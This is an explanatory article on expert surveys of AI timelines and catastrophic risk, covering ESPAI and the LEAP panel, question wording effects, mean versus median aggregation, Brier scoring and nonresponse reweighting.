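# Expert Forecasts of AI Timelines and Risks in Industry, Academia and Policy

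## Who is asked, what they are asked and how answers become a forecast

Most forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) concern either when machines will be able to do some kind of work or how likely they are to cause serious harm. Researchers call the first kind timelines. There is no accepted formula for calculating either, so people have been asking experts for more than fifty years.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes an early poll that the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists estimated how many years would pass before computers showed adult human intelligence. Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. Later surveys have reached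 far more people but still focus on timing and risk.

### The people who answer

Academic AI researchers have been surveyed most often. The largest survey of them is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues took part. These researchers know which methods work and how fast their own subfield has moved, but the paper notes that they are not trained forecasters. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive.

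Staff at AI companies see models before the public does and often know what their employer plans to build next, but some can't answer freely because of what they know. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a roughly monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. Several of its members skip questions on which they hold inside information, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Company staff also have a financial interest in the subject, as do the heads of these companies, whose forecasts usually reach the public through essays and interviews rather than questionnaires.

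Much human work is physical, and specialists in language models have no particular advantage in forecasting when machines will be able to do it. The ESPAI milestones include folding laundry, wiring a house and beating human runners over five kilometres with a two-legged robot. Roboticists know the obstacles to each, but they are no better placed than other engineers to predict how quickly chatbots will improve or whether households will buy a laundry-folding robot.

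Economists study how firms adopted earlier technologies and how wages and output changed as a result. Most have no inside knowledge of the next AI model, so it helps to give them an assumption about technical progress. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 working paper, respondents forecast the American economy first without conditions and then assuming that AI progress turns out to be "rapid". The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 401 ordinary Americans, 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or in policy, and 38 forecasters with strong track records.

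Policy analysts and security officials deal with misuse, accidents and rival states. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners between late April and mid-July 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. These practitioners know first-hand how attackers behave and how slowly agencies respond, but they know less about the AI systems themselves. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports agreement that the US government lacks independent capacity to test AI, which leaves officials dependent on what a model's maker chooses to disclose. The Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, supported the survey.

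Superforecasters serve as a comparison group. Most earned the name by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community; a few qualified through a later public contest. They need no expertise in AI. Their record is impressive, but *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) explains that the organisers chose geopolitical questions that would settle soon and that experts had placed between 10% and 90% likely. Over four years and more than 400 such questions, the superforecasting programme's average error scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals, who included intelligence analysts with access to classified information. According to the paper, there are sound statistical reasons to expect the programme's methods to help less and less as events become rarer. This matters for forecasts of human extinction, which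 would be among the rarest of events.

### Dates, probabilities and rankings

Survey designers ask these groups for three kinds of answers, all of which appear in the 2023 ESPAI. Respondents gave dates by which machines would reach certain abilities, gave probabilities for outcomes as bad as human extinction, and rated eleven scenarios, from deepfakes to engineered viruses, on a scale from no concern to extreme concern.

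When AI will match people, whether that will go well, and how concerned someone is about a scenario are different questions, though readers often treat the answers as interchangeable. A researcher who expects machines to match people by 2030 may also expect that to go well. Ratings of concern are even harder to convert into another measure, since Grace and colleagues could not tell whether respondents rated a scenario highly because they thought it likely, disastrous, or both. Someone might reasonably rank deepfakes above an engineered pandemic while believing that the pandemic would be thousands of times worse.

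Probabilities can also be conditional. Respondents to one ESPAI question had to assume that very capable machines will exist at some point, and then say how good or bad the long-run result would be. Suppose a respondent answers 5% for "extremely bad" but gives such machines only a 60% chance of arriving this century. Her unconditional probability of an extremely bad result from machines built this century is then about 3%.

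### What counts as human-level

The 2023 ESPAI used two definitions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines working without human help can do every task better than people and at lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

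The definitions of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL) are very close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Respondents nevertheless put FAOL 69 years later than HLMI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the wording of the survey question rules out that reading.

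Other surveys have used the same term for a lower standard. Müller and Bostrom, who coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a survey in 2012 and 2013, meant a machine able to do most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". Most professions cover much less than every task, and a typical human is easier to match than the cheapest competent worker, so a forecast date for one version of HLMI is little guide to the other.

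Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no single definition, but it usually means AI that matches people across most or all cognitive work. Unlike HLMI, it leaves out physical tasks. Sarma and colleagues list several variants. OpenAI's founding charter refers to "most economically valuable work". A group led by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks adapted tests from human psychology in ten areas, such as memory and reasoning. By that measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 was 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5 was 57%. Other definitions depend on whether a system can pursue its own goals or automate AI research.

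None of these definitions requires that anyone has lost a job, and machines may be able to do a job in some places years before they do most of it. Driverless cars already carry paying passengers in several American cities, within set areas and conditions. But when Murphy and colleagues asked what share of US ride-hailing trips such cars would provide in 2030, the median expert said 20%, which would leave people driving four trips in five. Companies first have to build the fleets, get permission to run them and bring the cost below that of a human driver.

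Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability first exists, then companies deploy it widely, and then society measurably changes. When American factories switched to electricity, productivity rose across the sector two to four decades after the first adopters made the change. Software spreads faster than dynamos did, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so the lag may be different for AI. Even so, some forecasts that seem to conflict are about different stages. An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

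### From an invitation list to a set of answers

A survey starts with a sampling frame, the list from which the organisers choose whom to invite. For the 2023 ESPAI, this was everyone who had recently published at one of five large AI conferences or in one journal. LEAP's frame also includes economists, company staff and policy specialists.

A survey's results can depend heavily on who is asked. Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups, including attendees of AGI conferences and the hundred most-cited authors in AI. They asked each group how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within 30 years of HLMI. The median answer was 90% among the conference attendees and 50% among the most-cited authors.

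Then most of those invited do not reply. Response rates in the same survey ran from 10% for a Greek professional association to 65% for the AGI conferences, and the 2023 ESPAI got answers from 15%. A low rate does no damage by itself. Nonresponse bias arises when the people who stay silent hold different views from the people who answer, and its size is simple to work out:

bias = (share who did not answer) × (average among those who answered − average among those who did not)

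Suppose that 15% of invitees reply to a survey and 40% of those who reply call AI a grave danger, while only 20% of the rest would have said so. The share among all invitees would then be 23%, so the survey overstates it by 17 percentage points (0.85 × the 20-point gap between the two groups).

The last term in the formula is unknown. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, declined to take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey, saying "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." If sceptics generally declined as he did, the published dates would be too early. Müller and Bostrom tested for this by picking 28 non-respondents and pressing them by personal email, and three responded. Two of them expected HLMI earlier than the average for their group, and the third's estimate fell between the group's median and its mean. These answers gave no evidence that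 the published dates were too early, but three are too few to settle the question.

Survey teams now have better tools for reducing selection bias. Grace and colleagues paid participants and kept the invitation vague about the survey's content, so that strong opinions on AI risk would have less influence on who took part. The LEAP team reweights its answers, so if young researchers reply more often than older ones, each young researcher's answer counts for less. Reweighting works for traits that the organisers can observe, such as age or employer, but it cannot correct for differences in opinion between people who share those traits.

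### Question formats

Surveys commonly ask about a date in one of two ways. A fixed-year question names a year and asks for a probability ("how likely by 2040?"). A fixed-probability question names a probability and asks for a year ("by what year is it 50% likely?"). A person with settled beliefs would give matching answers to both. In practice, answers to the fixed-year version tend to imply later dates, so ESPAI assigns half of the sample to each version and combines the results as follows.

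1. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for example 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090.
2. Analysts fit a smooth curve to the three points, which gives that person's probability for every year.
3. They average all the curves, year by year.
4. The year in which the average curve passes 50% becomes the headline date.

This date comes from the average of the respondents' curves, though press reports often present it as the middle respondent's answer. If half of a group is certain that HLMI will arrive in 2035 and the other half is certain that it will not arrive before 2080, the average curve stays at 50% for 45 years, even though no member believes the chance is 50%.

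For quantities such as a percentage or a sum of money, forecasters can give quantiles instead. A 25th-percentile forecast is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below. Murphy and colleagues asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median answers for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles were 9%, 18% and 28%, so the median expert saw a 25% chance of a figure below 9% and a 25% chance of one above 28%. That spread measures how unsure individual experts are. The experts also disagreed with one another. A quarter of them gave a 50th-percentile forecast of 9% or lower, and another quarter gave one of 30% or higher.

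Every format depends on resolution criteria, the rules fixed in advance that decide what counts as the answer, and these are hard to write well. Müller and Bostrom conceded afterwards that they should have defined "most human professions", which could mean most kinds of job or the jobs most people do. The LEAP team had to throw out a question about AI in school classrooms because forecasters had read it in opposite ways. Prediction websites such as Metaculus need precise outcomes that anyone can verify, and Sarma and colleagues suspect that this narrows what is being forecast and makes the dates on such sites earlier than those in surveys.

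### Mean and median

Researchers then have to summarize the answers. Suppose five people put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 60%. The median (the middle value) is 3%, while the mean (the sum divided by five) is 14%. If the fifth person raises their forecast from 60% to 90%, the mean rises to 20% and the median stays at 3%.

Real surveys show the same gap between median and mean. In Müller and Bostrom's data, the median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040 and the mean was 2081. The form accepted any year from 2012 to 5000, so a few very distant answers pulled the mean about four decades past the median. Both figures exclude the seven people who ticked "never".

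Which summary is better depends on its use. The median resists a single extreme answer, and Murphy and colleagues note that it combines forecasts well across many settings. But with a catastrophe, the extreme answer may be the one that matters. If a minister trusts the five forecasters equally, the sensible figure to plan on is the mean, 14%, because a one-in-five chance that the true risk is 60% is itself a large risk. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), discusses a compromise between the median and the mean called logarithmic pooling, which for a yes-or-no event amounts to taking the geometric mean of the odds. For these five forecasts it gives about 5%.

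The respondent who gives the median answer to one question may give an extreme answer to the next, so "the median expert" does not refer to a single person.

### Scoring a forecast

Resolution criteria make it possible to check who was right. The standard measure of accuracy for a yes-or-no event is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. A lower score is better, and the score equals (p − outcome)², where p is the forecast probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

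| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The squaring removes an incentive to exaggerate. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a weather forecaster whose pay is the probability she gave to whatever happened, with no squaring. If she believes rain is 30% likely and says so, she can expect 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. If she says 0%, she can expect 0.70.

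The Brier score removes that temptation. Let q be what a forecaster truly believes and p what she reports. The score she expects is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term on the last line depends only on her belief, so her report cannot change it. The first term is smallest, at zero, when p = q. Any other report worsens her expected score by the square of the difference between her report and her belief. Statisticians call such a rule strictly proper. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) defines a strictly proper rule as one under which the true probability is the only report that minimises the expected score.

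Similar rules exist for quantiles. For a 25th-percentile forecast, overshooting the outcome is penalised three times as heavily as undershooting by the same amount, which encourages forecasters to give a value they expect the outcome to exceed three times in four. The incentive holds only if rewards rise in proportion to accuracy. Large prizes for the top few can encourage extreme answers, since a cautious forecast seldom beats several hundred others.

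Forecasts can be scored only once the outcome is known. A forecast of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 cannot be scored until the century ends, 74 years from now, and if extinction does occur, nobody will be left to score it. Governments will have to decide long before then whether to believe a forecaster who says 5% or one who says 50%.

Forecasts of rare events are also hard to score, even over short periods. If a catastrophe doesn't occur this year, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.0001, and one who gave it 0.1% gets 0.000001. The scores are almost the same, although the forecasts differ by a factor of ten. Tetlock and colleagues think it could take centuries to learn who is well calibrated on such questions, meaning that the events they give a 1% chance happen about one time in a hundred.

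To avoid waiting for outcomes, researchers have tried scoring forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' answers. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested this method in *Reciprocal Scoring*. In one experiment, forecasters scored this way were as accurate as those scored on actual outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. That experiment used questions whose answers became known. On a question about 2100, a group that shares a mistake will still score well, because each member only has to predict the others' answers.

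The LEAP team asks the same people short-range and long-range questions to see whether those who prove accurate by 2027 or 2030 hold different views about the more distant future. Skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to long-range forecasting. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that better methods might bring only modest gains, and only over the next one to five years, but argue that even this would be worth a great deal in lives saved.

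## One-time surveys of AI researchers, 2012 to 2023

The most widely quoted dates for human-level AI come from surveys that a large group of researchers answered once. The best known is ESPAI, run by AI Impacts. A journal published the 2023 round in October 2025, but the researchers had answered it in October 2023, before most of the systems now in use existed. AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024, and in October 2025 its *FAQ* on the survey's methods listed the results as "coming soon".

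Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey of researchers' preferences, rather than their forecasts, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% said somewhat or much slower progress would make them most optimistic. The questions differ, so the two figures don't establish a trend.

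### The forecasts

Müller and Bostrom sent their questionnaire to 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied (31%). The four groups surveyed were participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in AGI conferences, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. Respondents gave the years by which they thought HLMI, in Müller and Bostrom's weaker sense, would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The median year for a 50% chance was 2040 in the AGI group, 2048 in the philosophy conference group and 2050 in each of the other two.

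Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and published the results as *Forecasting Extreme Labor Displacement* (2020). The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do 90% of paid human tasks within 25 years, or by 2043, and 99% within 50 years.

The first ESPAI survey, in 2016, went to authors from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences. In 2022 the organisers wrote to a random half of the authors at the same two conferences, and in 2023 they wrote to every author they could reach from six venues. They found email addresses for 20,066 of about 21,800 authors, and 1,607 of the messages bounced. A pilot had shown that offering $50 raised the response rate substantially, so they offered it to everyone.

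| ESPAI round | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

Small changes to the analysis can move these dates slightly. For example, AI Impacts first reported the 2022 HLMI date as 2059, and Grace and colleagues attributed the difference to revised code and data cleaning.

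In the 2023 survey, respondents as a group gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037. They also forecast when 39 narrower tasks would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do the task in under a year if it chose to. About 250 people answered on each task. They gave all but six tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. The exceptions included wiring a new house, which they gave an even chance within 17 years, and researching and writing a high-quality machine learning paper, within 19.

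The median respondent thought machines were unlikely to become vastly better than people at all professions soon after high-level machine intelligence was achieved, giving a 10% chance within two years and a 60% chance within thirty.

### One respondent's answers, step by step

In October 2023, AI researchers who were given probabilities and asked for dates gave median answers of 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI, 20 years for a 50% chance and 50 years for a 90% chance, according to *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis published by AI Impacts.

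Her three answers leave most years blank, so the analysts fill them in with a gamma distribution. This is a family of lopsided curves in which the chance of arrival at time t is proportional to

t^(k − 1) × e^(−t/θ)

where t is the number of years after the survey, k sets the shape of the curve and θ stretches it along the time axis. Let F(t) be the total probability that HLMI has arrived by time t. The analysts choose k and θ to make the following sum as small as possible:

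(F(5) − 0.10)² + (F(20) − 0.50)² + (F(50) − 0.90)²

With k = 1.6 and θ = 15.5, the curve comes within one percentage point of all three of this researcher's answers. It also gives probabilities for years she wasn't asked about, such as 24% by 2033 and 82% by 2063.

The last step is to average her curve with everyone else's. Suppose the only other respondent is a sceptic whose curve reaches 20% by 2063. Their average for that year is 51%, so their combined headline date falls just before 2063, compared with 2043 for her alone.

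A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot always fit three answers. In one example from Adamczewski, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%. However, replacing the gamma curves with ones that pass exactly through every answer hardly changed the group's forecast dates, mainly because most of the original fits were acceptable.

The averaging has a larger effect, especially for FAOL. One large cluster of respondents puts the probability of FAOL by 2100 close to 0%, and another puts it close to 100%. The low estimates keep the average down for centuries, and in Adamczewski's rerun of the original method the average doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Taking the median probability for each year avoids this but also gives less weight to the minority who expect FAOL soon. Adamczewski uses the median but reports "very low" confidence that it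 is an improvement.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

ESPAI randomly assigns respondents either fixed-probability questions, which ask for a year, or fixed-year questions, which ask for a probability. In 2023, the fixed-probability answers gave an even chance of HLMI by 2040, while the fixed-year answers gave an even chance by 2057. Because the groups were assigned at random, almost all of that 17-year gap must come from the wording.

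The median answers that Adamczewski extracted from the raw data show the same pattern:

| Milestone | Years until it is 10%, 50% and 90% likely | Probability within 10 years, 20 years and the longest period offered |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 | 10%, 30% and 50% (40 years) |
| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 | 0%, 2% and 10% (50 years) |

The typical respondent said HLMI would become 50% likely in 20 years, but gave it a 30% chance within 20 years when asked for a probability instead of a year. The longest period differs between the two rows because of a mistake in an earlier survey, which the organisers kept for consistency.

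Forecasts for individual jobs also differed depending on how the question was asked. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do all of a retail salesperson's work by 2043. Among those asked instead for the year in which this would become 50% likely, about 85% named a year before 2043.

One plausible reason, though only a guess, is that asking for a year implies that the event will happen, while asking for a probability makes it easy to answer zero. At least 15% of fixed-year respondents gave HLMI no chance within ten years. Grace and colleagues say they do not know which version is more accurate. They give the two equal weight, which is reasonable but not based on evidence.

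The effect of wording also complicates comparisons between surveys. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, and the median answer was 2040. Three years later, ESPAI's date was 2061. The later date may not mean that researchers had become more cautious, because ESPAI used a stricter definition of HLMI, gave half of its respondents the wording that produces later dates, and reported the average curve rather than the median answer.

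### Tasks and occupations

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is even larger, at 69 years in 2023 and more than 60 in both earlier rounds. The organisers assigned questions at random, so the people who answered about jobs were not a more sceptical group to begin with. Something about the questions must have produced the difference, and Grace and colleagues list several possibilities without settling on one.

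Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". People answering about FAOL were free to allow for wars or economic collapse, which would push their dates back. Adamczewski's figures make it possible to check how much disruption this would take. The average FAOL curve reaches 20% in 2051, when the HLMI curve is already slightly above 50%. If the two milestones are really the same event, and d is the chance that a disruption has prevented it by then, we need

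0.50 × (1 − d) = 0.20

which gives d = 60%. Respondents would have to think it more likely than not that a disaster would derail AI research within 28 years. Some may have believed that, but it seems far too pessimistic to explain most of the gap.

The FAOL group also answered other questions before giving a date for all occupations. They first forecast when machines could take over four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimated when that would happen. Their most common suggestions were computing and mathematical jobs, followed by jobs in science and healthcare. HLMI requires machines to master the hardest task, just as FAOL requires them to master the hardest job, but the survey did not prompt the HLMI group to think about what that task might be. The survey by Gruetzemacher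 and colleagues also suggests that including the hardest tasks makes forecasts later, since its respondents expected to wait twice as long for machines to do 99% of tasks as for 90%.

Respondents may also have misread the question. When the organisers tested the wording on researchers, it seemed possible that some took "occupations" to include physical work and "tasks" to exclude it, or thought that full automation meant employers had actually replaced their workers. Both readings contradict the definitions, but they are easy mistakes to make, and the RAND report described earlier makes the second one.

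A future round could separate these explanations by giving half of the HLMI group the same warm-up questions about jobs and by adding the no-disruption assumption to FAOL. On present evidence, the warm-up and misreading seem to matter more than fear of disruption, but nobody has measured their effects.

ESPAI respondents also estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, a question that uses neither definition. Grace and colleagues report that extending this rate of progress forwards gives a median of 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for FAOL. This gives the earlier date some support. But the question treats each area separately, and human-level performance in translation and in image recognition would not produce a machine that can do every job.

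All this makes it hard to justify any single headline date, since the 2023 survey gave 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. Articles report the HLMI date far more often. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles citing the 2023 results and found seven that reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. Sarma and colleagues cite 2047 as the median estimate, although they warn that different framings produce substantially different results.

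Adamczewski treats the two questions as versions of one question and pools the answers with equal weight. With the median in place of the mean, this gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Pooling makes it harder to choose whichever date suits an argument. But if the FAOL answers are late because people misunderstood the question, the pooled estimate includes that error. The range of answers is more informative than the midpoint. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

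### The 13-year shift

The forecast date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. Between the last two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and two widely publicised open letters warned about the dangers of AI. A plausible explanation is that researchers changed their minds after seeing the new systems.

Several duller explanations can be ruled out or nearly so:

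- **Chance.** Grace and colleagues tested the change among respondents who were asked for years and found that a difference this large would be very unlikely if opinion had stayed the same (p = 0.0001).
- **The wider invitation list.** The 2023 round added four venues, but authors from the original two made up 58% of the sample and had very similar opinions to the whole.
- **The mix of wordings.** Even the fixed-year version, which produces later dates, gave 34 years in 2023. The combined figure for 2022 was 37.
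- **The treatment of "never".** In 2022 the analysts replaced this answer with the latest year that anyone else had given, and in 2023 with 100 million years. If anything, the change would have made the 2023 date later.

The remaining difference between the two groups of respondents is real, and the new systems are the most likely cause. The survey can't confirm this because it did not follow the same people from one round to the next, and researchers impressed by ChatGPT may have become more willing to answer a 15-minute questionnaire about the future of AI. It also can't separate the effect of using the new models from the effect of a year of headlines about them.

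Respondents' views changed less than the thirteen-year shift in the 50% date suggests. The year by which HLMI was 10% likely moved only from 2029 to 2027. Of the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both rounds, respondents moved 21 earlier and 11 later, and the average change was one year. The 2023 HLMI curve flattens in its later part, taking 16 years to climb from 20% to 50% and another 63 to reach 80%. On a curve that flat, a modest rise in everyone's probabilities moves the 50% date by many years.

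The FAOL date moved even further, to 48 years earlier, but there is less reason to take this change at face value. Between 2016 and 2022, the date had moved 28 years later, even though language models improved enormously in that time. It is hard to think of any news about AI that would explain both changes.

### Which researchers answer

Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that every forecast in their survey varied by a statistically significant amount with the conference respondents attended. Two of the three conferences, ICML and IJCAI, were large general meetings. The third was devoted to human-level AI, and its attendees gave earlier dates and were more certain of them, probably because people who expect human-level AI in their lifetimes are more likely to attend a conference about it. A survey team could therefore get an earlier headline date by handing out more questionnaires at the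 third conference. Müller and Bostrom's survey fits the same pattern, since the median date from its AGI group was ten years earlier than the median from the most-cited authors.

ESPAI reduces this problem by inviting authors from broad, mainstream venues, and the similar answers from old and new venues in 2023 suggest that the choice among such venues matters little. But answers still differed by background. Grace and colleagues report that respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. According to AI Impacts, researchers in this group were also less likely to take part, responding at 84% of the overall rate. If they had replied as often as others, the HLMI date would have been slightly earlier.

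ESPAI paid participants and kept its invitation vague, but enthusiasts could still be overrepresented among those who replied. A 2025 survey of AI researchers collected 53% more answers than ESPAI, but only 4% of the people invited took part, so this bias could be much larger.

Even a perfectly representative sample would consist of people who build AI systems but have no record of predicting them, and Grace and colleagues warn against treating researchers' answers as a reliable guide. The answers also vary so widely that most must be far off. Asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, 15% of respondents said 4% or less and another 15% said 75% or more. Few seem to realise how divided they are. Only 10% said they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI.

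Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues that such guesses are worth collecting because governments have to guess anyway. A decision to regulate AI or leave it alone depends on some view of what is coming, and thousands of informed estimates may be better than one official's hunch. The average of many poor guesses can be surprisingly accurate if their errors cancel out. The wording experiments are troubling because errors caused by a question's wording push most respondents in the same direction, so surveying more people doesn't remove them.

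## A monthly panel of experts with scored questions

The Forecasting Research Institute designed LEAP to avoid two problems with ESPAI, which surveys a different group of researchers in each round and pays them the same amount regardless of accuracy. LEAP asks the same people five or six questions about once a month and gives prizes for accuracy. The institute plans to continue for at least three years and had completed ten surveys, which it calls waves, by early July 2026. Sarma and colleagues think that following the same people may help to separate genuine changes of mind from noise and to show which experts respond best to new evidence.

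### The panel

In total, 339 experts completed at least one of the first three waves, which the institute ran in 2025.

| Group | Experts | Where the institute looked for them |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 76 | Highly cited authors and authors of top-rated conference papers |
| Industry | 76 | Contributors to leading models and staff of the best-funded AI companies |
| Economics | 68 | Highly cited authors on AI and technology, a standing panel of US economists, and conferences on AI |
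| Policy | 119 | Research staff at think tanks and institutes that work on AI |

The institute wanted people policymakers would be likely to consult, and many panelists are prominent. Twenty of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and twelve panelists have appeared on *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI. Their forecasts reflect the views of well-known experts, which may differ from those of a typical AI engineer.

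Two comparison groups, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public, answer the same questions. The institute chose most of the public group because they had worked hard in its earlier studies. It weights the public's answers to match the US population on traits such as age, income and party, but people who volunteer for long forecasting exercises are probably unusual in other ways.

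Of the roughly 4,000 experts on the institute's lists for the four fields, 280 completed a survey, or about 7%. That is about half the response rate of the 2023 ESPAI, although LEAP takes much more of people's time. The other experts on the panel presumably joined through recommendations from colleagues and similar routes. The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, then by only 4% between the second and the third.

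### Questions, pay and prizes

An expert who completes all twelve surveys in a year earns $2,000, or about $167 per survey. Superforecasters earn half as much, and members of the public earn $8 per survey. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each of the first three surveys, about twice as long as the median expert, who spent 44 minutes.

The accuracy prizes use proper scoring rules, which reward honest forecasts. Human judges and language models award other prizes for the best written explanations. The institute keeps the judging criteria secret so that forecasters can't tailor their explanations to them. Across all groups, the first three waves produced 1.7 million words of explanation, more than 600,000 of them from experts and superforecasters.

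Each question comes with background information, a recent figure where one exists, and resolution criteria. The criteria can matter more than anything a forecaster knows about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and LEAP co-author, discusses a question about whether AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics. A problem counts as solved only once the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, which its rules don't allow until at least two years after publication. Mayland gave a 40% chance for 2030 but 2% for 2027, and the 2% was almost entirely due to Clay's rules.

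No outside source can settle some questions, such as whether AI progress has been "rapid". The institute plans to resolve these by asking the panel when the date arrives, so forecasters have to predict what their fellow panelists will say. This allows the questions to be scored, but it also caused the most serious dispute about LEAP so far, discussed at the end of this section.

### Correcting for who replied

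Few of the people on the panel's lists took part, so it could easily have ended up with too many people who hold strong views on AI. Murphy and colleagues checked for this by comparing respondents with invitees. The two groups were similar in experience and in how often other researchers cited their work, but 28% of respondents had ties to Effective Altruism, compared with 14% of invitees. Effective Altruism is a movement concerned with how to use resources to do the most good, and reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe is one of its main causes. The institute defined ties broadly, counting anyone who works on AI safety or catastrophic risk.

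People tied to Effective Altruism make up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents. To correct for this, the analysts weight each respondent by their group's share of invitees divided by its share of respondents. The weight is 14 ÷ 28 = 0.5 for people tied to Effective Altruism and 86 ÷ 72 ≈ 1.2 for everyone else. If the first group gives an event an average probability of 40% and everyone else gives it 20%, weighting lowers the overall average from about 26% to about 23%.

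- Unweighted average: 0.28 × 40% + 0.72 × 20% = 25.6%
- Weighted average: 0.14 × 40% + 0.86 × 20% = 22.8%

The correction moves the average by less than three percentage points, even though one group's forecast is twice the other's. In general, it moves an average by 14% of the gap between the two groups, so it would change a result by ten points only if the groups were more than 70 points apart. It is therefore not surprising that Murphy and colleagues saw no meaningful change in their overall results when they gave this group less weight.

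The analysts have to match several traits at once, including age, gender, continent and education. They use raking, a method from opinion polling that adjusts the weights to fit one trait at a time, cycling through the traits repeatedly until all of them fit reasonably well. After raking, people tied to Effective Altruism made up 12% of the weighted panel.

The panel also has too few people from the leading AI labs, who were 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. Reweighting the responses by raking raised their share to 16%, so each counts roughly twice. But this cannot correct for any difference in opinion between the lab staff who replied and those who didn't.

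### Work, electricity and AI's place in history

The median expert on the panel expected AI use to grow severalfold by 2030.

| Outcome | Starting level | Median forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% | 18% |
| US electricity used to train and run AI | 1% | 7% |
| Adults who use AI for companionship or emotional support every day | 6% | 15% |
| Global private investment in AI, per year | $130 billion | $260 billion |

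Seven percent of US electricity is about one and a half times what all the country's data centres used for all purposes, including AI, at the time of the survey. A quarter of the experts forecast 5% or less, but even 5% would be five times the starting level. For 2040, the median expert forecast 12% for electricity and 30% for daily companionship.

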